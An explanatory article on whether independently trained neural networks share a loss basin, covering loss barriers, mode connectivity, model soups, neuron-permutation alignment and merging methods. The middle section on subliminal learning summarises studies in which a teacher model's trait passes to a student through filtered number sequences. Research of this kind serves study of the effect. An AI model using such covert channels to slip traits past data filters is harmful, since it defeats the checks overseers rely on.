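# Do independently trained neural networks share a loss basin in representation space, and can they be merged without a common checkpoint?

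## What are loss basins, representations and model merging?

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one, most simply by averaging the numbers that define them. It tends to work when the networks share part of their training and to fail when they were trained separately from the start. Researchers usually explain this geometrically, saying that networks with shared training lie in the same valley of low error, called a loss basin, while regions of high error separate networks trained independently.

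### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model has many billions. The list of all a network's weights, θ, is a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. All networks of a given design are points in the same weight space.

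The loss, L(θ), measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on some set of data, so lower is better. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape over weight space, with training as a walk downhill. Training normally starts at a randomly chosen point, called a random initialisation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, then takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a little that way. It repeats this many thousands of times. The starting weights and the order of the examples are both random, so two runs of the same program end at different points.

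A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Two models fine-tuned from the same saved weights have a common checkpoint. Independently trained networks have no common checkpoint because each starts from its own random weights.

### The loss barrier and linear mode connectivity

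Suppose two networks have the same design, with weights θA and θB. For any number λ between 0 and 1, the weights λθA + (1 − λ)θB define another network of that design, somewhere on the straight line between the two. At λ = 1/2 it is their plain average. To find out whether such blends still work, one measures the loss along the line. The usual formula for the result, the loss barrier, goes back to Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*:

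B(θA, θB) = max over λ in [0, 1] of { L(λθA + (1 − λ)θB) − [λL(θA) + (1 − λ)L(θB)] }

The first term is the loss of the blended network. The square bracket is a linear interpolation between the two parents' losses. The barrier is the largest amount by which the blended network's loss exceeds this interpolation. It cannot be negative, because the two values are equal at both ends.

In an invented example, network A has a loss of 0.30, network B has a loss of 0.40, and the network made by averaging their weights has a loss of 2.15. The mean of A's and B's losses is 0.35, so the excess is 2.15 − 0.35 = 1.80. This is a very high barrier because assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so the averaged network has lost almost all of A's and B's ability. If its loss were 0.36 instead, the excess would be 0.01.

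Measuring the loss only at the midpoint gives a lower bound on the barrier, since the loss might peak elsewhere on the line. This rarely matters much in practice, because barriers typically peak at the midpoint, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024). Careful studies still sample the whole line. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values of λ in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

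The definition also varies slightly from paper to paper. Frankle and colleagues measure the error rate instead of the loss and subtract the plain mean of the two parents' errors. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the worse parent's loss, which would turn the 1.80 above into 1.75. All these versions agree when the parents are equally good. When they are not, the plain mean can produce a barrier where there is no hump. For example, a loss that climbs steadily from 0.30 to 0.40 has a barrier of zero by the formula above and 0.05 by the plain mean.

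Two networks have linear mode connectivity (LMC) if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" here is a trained, low-loss solution. The threshold for "close" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues allowed the error to rise by up to two percentage points to allow for noise.

Experimenters measure loss at points along the straight line between two networks. Frankle and colleagues interpret flat loss along that line as "meaning the networks are in the same, linearly connected minimum". Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged pairs of very wide networks, found that accuracy held up, and concluded that the networks were in one basin "in terms of test accuracy". *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) reasons in the other direction, from a shared basin to a barrier near zero. If a basin is a region where loss does not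 rise along the straight line from one good model to another, then a low barrier and a shared basin are two descriptions of the same finding, and inferring one from the other adds no evidence.

The picture of a valley can also mislead, because LMC is a property of a pair of networks. Two networks that each have LMC with a third may not have it with each other. Song and Zheng define a basin as the set of all weights whose loss is within a small margin of the loss at some minimum, which allows a basin to be curved. In a basin shaped like a banana, straight lines from the middle to each end may stay at low loss, while the line from end to end crosses a region of higher loss.

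### Curved paths between independent networks

Bent valleys seem to exist. In 2018 two groups, working separately, joined independently trained image classifiers by curved paths along which the loss hardly rose. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks and connected them with a curve that had one adjustable bend, itself a full set of weights. They repeatedly picked random points on the curve, computed the loss there, and moved the bend to lower it. Loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished curves, but not along straight lines between the same kinds of endpoints. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error in the middle of the line reached 90% for one design, VGG-16, which is the error rate of random guessing. For two other designs, the worst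 error on the line was 80% and 66%.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method from molecular physics to connect two trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the two and adjusted each one to reduce its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the average test error was 8.5% at the ends of the chain and 8.9% at the worst point between them. They suggested that trained networks might be "points on a single connected manifold of low loss" rather than the bottoms of separate valleys.

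Both studies used classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found such paths for a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and for a contrastive model, which matches photographs with captions. Their procedure moves some of one network's layers slightly towards the other's, rescales them, trains until the loss is low again, and repeats. For the diffusion model this took 16,400 rounds and 59 hours on one graphics card. Along the contrastive model's path, training accuracy never fell below 0.95, whereas with the elastic-band method it dropped to 0.05. Diffusion models partway along the path had almost the same training loss as those at the ends but generally produced worse pictures, by the usual measure of image quality.

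It is tempting to conclude that if a low road joins two networks, one can average them. One cannot. The average of two sets of weights sits at the midpoint of the straight line, and a curved path is useful precisely because it goes somewhere else. The smooth curve of Garipov and colleagues makes this plain. With the bend written as θ and the endpoints as θA and θB, its points are

(1 − t)²θA + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²θB, for t from 0 to 1.

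At the midpoint of the curve, t = 1/2, the network is one quarter θA, one quarter θB and one half θ. Finding θ took further training on the data, so it could not have been computed from the two parents alone. Yao and colleagues' path depends even more heavily on retraining, since every step includes some. A curved path therefore gives information about the shape of the low-loss region, but only LMC implies that the average itself will work.

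Independently trained networks usually don't share a loss basin. Part of the reason may be superficial, since one can reorder the neurons inside a network without changing what it computes, and two networks may differ mainly in that order.

### Representations and kernels

A network can be described by its weights or by what its layers compute from an input. Each layer produces one number, called an activation, for each neuron. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of these activations. In the notation of Ito and colleagues, the representation at layer ℓ is z_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ z_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ), where z₀ is the input, W_ℓ and b_ℓ are the layer's weights and constants, and σ is the non-linear function.

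Two networks' representations are hard to compare directly. Suppose a layer in one model has two neurons and represents photographs of a cat, a dog and a lorry as (3, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 3). Suppose the corresponding layer in a second model has three neurons and represents the same photographs as (1, 2, 2), (4, 5, 2) and (2, 1, −2). The two models' vectors have different numbers of entries, and no neuron in one model has an obvious partner in the other.

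The kernel, also known as the Gram matrix, removes this difficulty. It is the table of dot products between a model's representations of every pair of inputs in a fixed set. To take a dot product, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For the cat and the dog, the first model gives 3 × 6 + 0 × 3 = 18, and the second gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 18 as well. The rest of the table agrees too:

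| | cat | dog | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| dog | 18 | 45 | 9 |
| lorry | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Both models place the dog nearer to the cat than to the lorry, and to exactly the same degree, even though they use different numbers of neurons. A kernel's size depends only on the number of inputs, so three photographs give a three-by-three table whatever the width of the layer. We can therefore average any two kernels entry by entry if they cover the same inputs. For example, if another model's entry for the cat and the dog were 6, averaging it with the 18 above would give 12.

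A kernel records how a model relates its inputs to each other, but not which neuron does what or how later layers turn the representation into an answer. It also cannot replace the network, because it doesn't cover new inputs or produce answers. The table above, for example, has no row for a fourth photograph and cannot classify anything by itself.

### Merging, ensembles and distillation

Methods for combining trained networks differ in what they combine and in how much compute the result needs. Weight averaging merges the networks' weights into one network of the original size, "no more expensive in compute or memory than either input model" (*Git Re-Basin*, 2022). An ensemble keeps all the networks, runs each of them on every input and averages their outputs, so an ensemble of ten equally sized networks needs about ten times as much compute as one network.

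Averaging networks' weights is different from averaging their outputs, which is called ensembling. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines the two operations side by side. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. If model A has weights 2 and 1, and model B has weights 1 and 3, then for an input of 1 they output 2 and 3, and their ensemble outputs 2.5. Averaging the weights gives 1.5 and 2, so the merged model outputs 3. The results differ because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output, and the average of two products is generally not the product of the averages. In a deep network, these discrepancies pass through many layers and can make the output useless. An ensemble avoids this problem because it combines only outputs. It therefore works for independently trained networks, and for networks with different designs as long as their outputs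 mean the same thing.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or representations of one or more existing networks, its teachers. The student takes no more compute to run than any other single network of its size, and its design can differ from the teachers', but producing it requires data and a round of training. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) uses "merging" only for combining networks directly in weight space, without additional training data and with little or no optimisation, which excludes distillation. Others use the word more loosely for any procedure that turns several models into one, including some that end by training a student.

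Weight averaging needs a straight line of low loss between the networks' weights, which independently trained networks usually do not have. In *Model Merging via Averaged Representational Similarity* (2026), Wang, Subramaniam and colleagues raise the question of whether such networks might still share a loss basin in representation space. If they do, averaging their kernels instead of their weights might produce a single better network without a common checkpoint.

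## Why can models from a common checkpoint be averaged?

Two networks that share only a small part of their training can still be averaged into a network that works. Frankle and colleagues showed this by training one network for a while, copying it, and then training the two copies separately to the end.

### Copying a network partway through training

The experiment trains a network from random weights for k steps, then makes two copies and trains both to the end, using a different random order of examples and different random alterations to the images for each. It then measures the barrier in test error along the straight line between the finished copies. Repeating this for many values of k shows how much shared training two networks need before their average works.

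With k = 0, the copies share their random starting weights and nothing else. For four of the five networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. The exception was LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), where it rose by less than one percentage point. As k grew, the other barriers shrank too, and all of them fell below the two-point threshold within the first fifth of training:

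| Network and dataset | Barrier gone from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The two ImageNet results depend on measuring error on the test images. On the training images, ResNet-50's barrier vanished later, and Inception-v3's did not vanish at any k tested.

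Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could explain the trend by itself. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for the full length, regardless of k, and the barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The networks were also far from fully trained when they were copied. As the table shows, their error was still well above its final value, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones.

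The finished copies also lay far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between them was more than half the distance the network travels over all of training. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this distance shrank steadily as k grew, with no sudden change where the barrier vanished, and the copies still disagreed on roughly as many images as before. Early training therefore determines which basin the copies end in, but they can still differ substantially within it.

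### From shared training to model soups

Fine-tuning is this experiment with a very large k, except that the data usually change when the copies separate. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned two copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet on each of several datasets, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, and some blends did slightly better than both. Two networks trained on the same data from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

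The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space than the networks trained from scratch, but how much closer depended on the dataset. On ordinary photographs, the distance was 193 between two fine-tuned networks and 815 between two trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255. The networks trained from scratch still had a barrier on the X-rays, and the extra distance seems too small to explain it.

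Neyshabur and colleagues also compared two networks' representations at a given layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures their similarity from 0 to 1. In the first block of layers, the score on chest X-rays was 0.82 for two fine-tuned networks and 0.009 for two trained from scratch. These scores come from one network design and one medical dataset, so they may not be typical of independently trained networks.

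Engineers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best result. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) made practical use of the shared basin by averaging the models' weights instead. Its "greedy soup" method sorts the models by accuracy on held-out data, then tries adding them to the average one at a time, keeping each only if the average's accuracy on that data does not fall.

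"Model soups" fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on ImageNet. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, the average of all 72 reached 79.97%, and a greedy soup, which averaged five selected models, reached 81.03%. An ensemble did slightly better at 81.19%, but takes more compute to run. On five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, the greedy soup had a larger advantage over the best single model, 50.75% against 47.83%. With 58 fine-tuned versions of a bigger model, a soup of 14 reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the version that scored best on held-out data.

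Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when averaging two models' weights beats averaging their outputs. If α is the second model's share, then

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½ α(1 − α)(V − C)

C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models. It is positive where the loss curves upwards, which favours the soup. V is never negative, so it favours the ensemble. It grows with the disagreement between the two models' outputs, but is small when the soup's predictions are confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well, except for models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate.

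In that study, high learning rates also produced most of the barriers between fine-tuned models. A common checkpoint therefore makes a shared basin likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that text models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can end up in separate basins with different generalization strategies.

### Longer training and models from the wild

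The soups combined models trained for the same task. People who merge language models usually want to combine different skills, and the models may have trained for a long time since they separated. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured the effect of this longer training. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 3.5 into separate experts on mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety. They saved each expert at eight points, from a quarter to five times its optimal training duration, which is the duration that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

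The average barrier between pairs of experts rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimum. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the experts never left the pretrained basin. They credit this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the checkpoint's weights and trains only a small correction to them. That is plausible, but they did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and they tested only one model family and one training recipe. A barrier of 0.35 is also well above zero. In the usual units for language models, it means the probability of the correct next word falls by about 30% in a typical case.

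Accuracy fell much more than the barrier might suggest. After training for five times the optimal duration, plain averages of the five experts had lost 14 to 23 percentage points. In mathematics, the largest merged model fell from 64.8% with barely trained experts to 20.3%. Even at the optimal duration, averaging the middle-sized experts removed almost all the benefit of fine-tuning. The merged model scored 33.5% across the four domains with accuracy scores, compared with 33.2% for the original checkpoint and an average of 42.2% for the separate experts on their own subjects.

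Another method, TIES, did best with experts trained past their optimum. It drops the smallest changes to the weights and, where experts changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the prevailing direction. Its success suggests that the experts' changes were interfering with each other inside a shared basin. A low barrier between two models rules out a collapse when those two are averaged, but a blend of five may still lose some of what each model learned.

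These experts at least had clearly separate subjects. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took models as they found them. For each of four Llama and Qwen checkpoints, they collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions with overlapping or conflicting purposes, merged random subsets of two to twelve with six methods, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only the oldest and simplest method, task arithmetic, reliably improved on the original checkpoint. It computes

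merged weights = θ₀ + λ(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

where θ₀ is the checkpoint, each δ is the change that one fine-tuning run made to it, and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. Plain averaging is the case λ = 1/n. With enough models in the merge, task arithmetic beat the checkpoint and every individual version, but the gain was generally under 1% on average. TIES, so useful for the Qwen experts, stayed close to the checkpoint's own performance. Merging models from a common checkpoint is therefore fairly safe, but how much it improves them depends on what they learned after separating.

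### Hidden traits and shared coordinates

Research on subliminal learning also suggests that models from one checkpoint share something that other models lack. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. This effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model.

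Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting weights, which a short calculation illustrates. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is small. Let J be the table of how much each output changes per small change in each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of this step with δ is |Jδ|², which cannot be negative. So a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data, even lists of numbers, never moves the student against the teacher's change and usually moves it partly in the same direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee does not hold.

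Later experiments mostly support the finding that numbers carry a trait much better between copies of one model than between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. The same seems to hold for a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and students trained on its answers. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to as much as 60%, while a student from another family, Nemotron, gained nothing measurable.

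Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. Such directions did not carry over well between models. Adding a trait's vector to a model helped it predict numbers written by another copy of itself with that trait, but adding OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen with the same trait.

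Subliminal learning is ambiguous evidence, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with full fine-tuning in Pythia, a small model. They also found it between models with different random starts, training data and architectures, so a common checkpoint is not strictly necessary for it.

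Starting from the same trained model made a large difference when the students learned from numbers. Among the Pythia students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same trained model. It rose by 6 points when they shared only their random starting weights, and by 0.8 when they shared neither those weights nor the order of the training data. In OLMo models, sharing the random starting weights without the training data gave no advantage. This fits the copying experiment, where sharing random starting weights was rarely sufficient.

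The advantage largely vanished when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of numbers. Those probabilities include animal names, so they can convey the preference directly. When Tang and colleagues excluded the animal names from training, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between copies of the same model. Models from one checkpoint seem to be able to exchange information through their shared internal coordinates, while other pairs seem to depend more on what the outputs mean.

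### What the common checkpoint supplies

Models fine-tuned from a common checkpoint can be averaged partly because their neurons are in the same order. If the fifth neuron of a layer responds to wheels in the checkpoint, it will probably still do so in both fine-tuned models, so averaging combines two versions of a wheel detector. Song and Zheng describe the pretrained weights as an anchor that ties each neuron to a role. In two independently trained networks, the fifth neuron may respond to wheels in one and fur in the other, and the average may not respond usefully to either. Starting both networks from the same random weights does not prevent this, probably because the neurons have no settled roles yet and can take on different ones in each run.

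Models from a common checkpoint also have matching directions. Many features correspond to a combination of neurons, that is, a direction in activation space. If the direction for "cat" is the same in both models, averaging preserves it, and a change that one model learned has a similar meaning in the other. Blank and colleagues' vectors are fairly direct evidence of this.

Finally, the models are close together. Song and Zheng give a bound for the plain average of two models:

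L(average) − ½[L(θA) + L(θB)] ≤ (S/8) |θA − θB|²

Here S is the greatest curvature of the loss, and |θA − θB| is the distance between the models. Halving the distance cuts the largest possible excess to a quarter. This is only an upper limit, though, and Frankle and colleagues' copies were far apart yet had almost no barrier between them. A small distance is therefore sufficient for a low barrier but not necessary, and it probably explains less than the agreement between neurons and directions. Independently trained networks normally lack all three, and neuron order is the simplest to repair afterwards.

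## Can reordering neurons bring separately trained networks into one basin?

Two networks can compute the same function, yet averaging their weights can still produce a useless network. One such network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. For x = 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0. For x = −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3.

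Swapping the two neurons changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output weights at (1, 1), so the network still computes |x|. But the average of the original and swapped networks has input weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero for every x. More generally, a blend with weight λ on one network and 1 − λ on the other computes |2λ − 1| × |x|, which shrinks toward zero as λ approaches 1/2. This barrier comes entirely from the order of the neurons. Swapping them back removes it because the two networks then have identical weights.

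The same trick works in any hidden layer. Let P be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles a list. To reorder layer ℓ, one replaces its weights W_ℓ with PW_ℓ, its constants b_ℓ with Pb_ℓ, and the next layer's weights W_(ℓ+1) with W_(ℓ+1)Pᵀ. The next layer then receives each activation from its new position, and the output does not change. Three layers of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways, and *Git Re-Basin* gives a figure of 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. Even if training always found the same solution, two independent runs would almost certainly produce it with its neurons in different orders.

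### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order are the main cause of the loss barriers between independently trained networks. Informally, they proposed that most networks SGD finds belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version applies only to networks above some minimum width. If the conjecture is right, the many separate basins are copies of the same basin with the neurons in a different order.

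ReLU networks have another symmetry, since doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. Entezari and colleagues leave this symmetry out of their analysis because SGD tends to reach balanced weights, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering of the neurons.

Trying every order is impractical for a network of any useful size, so the researchers tested the idea indirectly. They randomly shuffled the neurons of one trained network to produce a set of copies. Some reordering is certain to remove the barrier between any two of these copies. They then compared the barriers between copies with those between independently trained networks, using more than 3,000 networks of various designs, widths and depths. The two sets of barriers were very similar. In simple networks, both rose and then fell as the layers got wider, and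 both grew quickly with depth.

Independently trained networks therefore behave *as if* they were shuffled copies of one network, but *Git Re-Basin* points out that the results would look the same if there were several kinds of solution, with barriers both within each kind and between them. In the deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, for example, the barrier between independent networks was 0.84 to 0.90 on datasets with ten classes and 0.99 on one with a hundred, which corresponds to a fall from nearly perfect training accuracy to random guessing. Most unaligned pairs of deep networks would probably have barriers this high, whether or not a good reordering exists.

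Entezari and colleagues also searched for good neuron orders using simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones. This lowered the barrier for shallow networks on easy datasets but not for deep ones. But the search also failed on shuffled copies of a single deep network, where a perfect order certainly exists, so its failure on independent networks is weak evidence against the conjecture. Testing the conjecture properly required a better search method.

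### Matching neurons by their weights or their activations

*Git Re-Basin* presents a method called weight matching, which looks for the reordering π of network B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to network A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector θB, so minimising the distance |θA − π(θB)| is the same as maximising the dot product θA · π(θB).

The difficulty is that each table of weights sits between two layers of neurons. Reordering one layer shuffles its rows, and reordering the layer before it shuffles its columns, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that there is probably no fast method that always succeeds. Weight matching settles for a good combination and works on one layer at a time:

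1. Start with B's neurons in the order that training left them.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random and keep the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score every possible pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in B. The score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to match.
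5. Do the same for the remaining layers, and repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

In symbols, the table of scores for layer ℓ is

W_ℓᴬ P_(ℓ−1) (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_(ℓ+1)ᴬ)ᵀ P_(ℓ+1) W_(ℓ+1)ᴮ

where P_(ℓ−1) and P_(ℓ+1) are the current reorderings of the neighbouring layers. Step 4 is a linear assignment problem, the same kind of problem as giving each of n workers one of n jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

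In the |x| example, A has input weights (1, −1), B has (−1, 1), and all the output weights are 1. Pairing A's first neuron with B's first neuron scores 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0. Pairing it with B's second neuron scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. A's second neuron scores 0 with B's second and 2 with B's first, so keeping the order scores 0 in total and swapping scores 4. The algorithm therefore swaps the neurons, which removes the barrier.

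The procedure always stops, though not necessarily at the best order. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. The average of two ResNet-50s classified about 7% of ImageNet photographs correctly after a single pass, and 51% when the algorithm ran until nothing changed.

Activation matching, which is older than weight matching, runs both networks on the same inputs, records how strongly each neuron responds to each input, and pairs neurons with similar responses. Each layer then becomes a separate assignment problem, so one pass is enough. Unlike weight matching, this method requires having suitable data and running both networks on them.

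Activation matching uses information about what the neurons do, but in *Git Re-Basin*'s experiments it performed only about as well as weight matching, which was orders of magnitude faster. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* found that weight matching is more fragile. It relied on large weights, which appear late in training, and it failed on partly trained networks and on networks with most of their weights pruned, even when a good reordering existed.

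Weight matching tries to minimise the distance between two networks, but Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that it barely reduces that distance. It mostly aligns each layer's leading singular vectors, the directions in which the weights stretch their input the most. These directions have the greatest influence on what the layer computes, which seems to be why a merged network that preserves them can work even if the original networks are still far apart.

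### How wide the networks must be

On MNIST, reordering removed the barrier between independently trained networks, and the averaged network had a lower test loss than either parent. On CIFAR-10, *Git Re-Basin* was the first to demonstrate a zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets. This is the paper's strongest evidence that separate training runs can end in one basin.

This result depended on width. Two ResNet-20s of the standard size still had a clear barrier after weight matching, and the barrier shrank to zero only as the layers got wider. Ito and colleagues give the width needed as about 32 times the standard one. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the networks that connected were about a thousand times as large as an ordinary ResNet-20. (At extreme widths, some networks connect without any reordering at all.)

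On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. The merged ResNet-50 reached 51% accuracy, compared with close to zero for plain averaging and about 76% for a single ResNet-50. Averaging shrinks activations, so reaching 51% also required a correction step afterwards. *Git Re-Basin* suggests that a wider network would have closed the gap, but did not test this on ImageNet.

The paper also lists cases where its methods fail, including networks early in training, VGG networks trained on MNIST, small networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings. These failures cannot refute the conjecture, because the algorithm might have missed a good order. There are so many possible orders that *Git Re-Basin* calls the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for any realistically wide network, which defends the conjecture against these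 failures but is also a weakness in it.

*Git Re-Basin* does, however, disprove the stronger idea that *all* good networks of one design share a basin once reordered. In its small counterexample, the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the task is to pick out those with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B checks them in the opposite order. Both compute the same function, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), which is zero in the correct quarter of the square and negative elsewhere.

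There are only four ways to reorder B, two for each layer, and all of them leave a barrier. In the original order, for instance, the first-layer weights of A and B are opposites, so they cancel and the averaged network outputs −1 for every point. Reordering cannot help because it moves neurons only within a layer, and A and B perform the corresponding steps in different layers.

The example uses hand-chosen weights, so it does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns only networks that SGD finds. But it shows that a network's design alone does not guarantee a shared basin. Training must favour solutions that do similar things in the same layers, and *Git Re-Basin* does not explain why it does.

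### From pairs to larger groups

LMC is a property of pairs, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes it as often emerging once one accounts for symmetries. The claim that all independently trained networks share one basin is much stronger, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes two versions of it:

- **Weak connectivity:** for every pair of networks, some reordering of one removes the barrier to the other. A network may need a different order for each partner.
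- **Strong connectivity:** every network has a single order of its own, and once all the networks are in these orders, there is no barrier between any two of them.

Suppose we reorder networks A and B so that each matches C. Under weak connectivity, the barrier between the reordered A and B can still be high. A different order of B would match A, but B might then no longer match C, so there may be no way to average all three.

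A convex basin contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For many networks to lie in one such basin, each must have a fixed position in it, and so a fixed ordering of its neurons. Only strong connectivity therefore supports the idea of a single convex basin, but it does not prove it. The average of three networks lies inside the triangle they form, and loss can be high there even if it is low along all three edges.

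The formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues differs from both definitions. It says that each network θ₁ has one reordering that removes its barrier to every network in the set, with the others left unchanged. Since θ₁ is also in the set, its reordered copy must have no barrier to θ₁ itself. Any two networks in their original order would then be connected by two straight lines of low loss that meet at the reordered copy of one of them. There is no direct evidence for this, and most researchers who cite the conjecture seem to mean strong or weak connectivity.

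Most early experiments supported only weak connectivity. *Simultaneous linear connectivity* tested the strong version by training three networks, A, B and C, aligning A and B separately with C, and measuring the loss barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when A and B were aligned directly with each other.

The same study matched two VGG-16s at the end of training and found that the resulting order also worked on copies saved earlier. With this reordering, the error barrier was between 3 and 8 percentage points throughout training, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without it. The order also worked for other networks that had branched off from the same two runs after their basins were settled. So a single reordering seems to align one whole basin with another, which is more than weak connectivity requires.

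### Merging three or more networks

*Git Re-Basin* merges larger groups of networks with a method called MergeMany. It repeatedly picks one network and reorders its neurons to match the average of the others. It then averages all the networks. With five small networks trained on MNIST, the merged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for its parents, but its accuracy was slightly lower (98.3%, compared with at least 98.5% for each parent). *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a flaw in this method. The networks are not aligned at the start, so the average of the others is probably a poor network outside any basin, and matching a good network to it makes little sense. The paper instead proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation.

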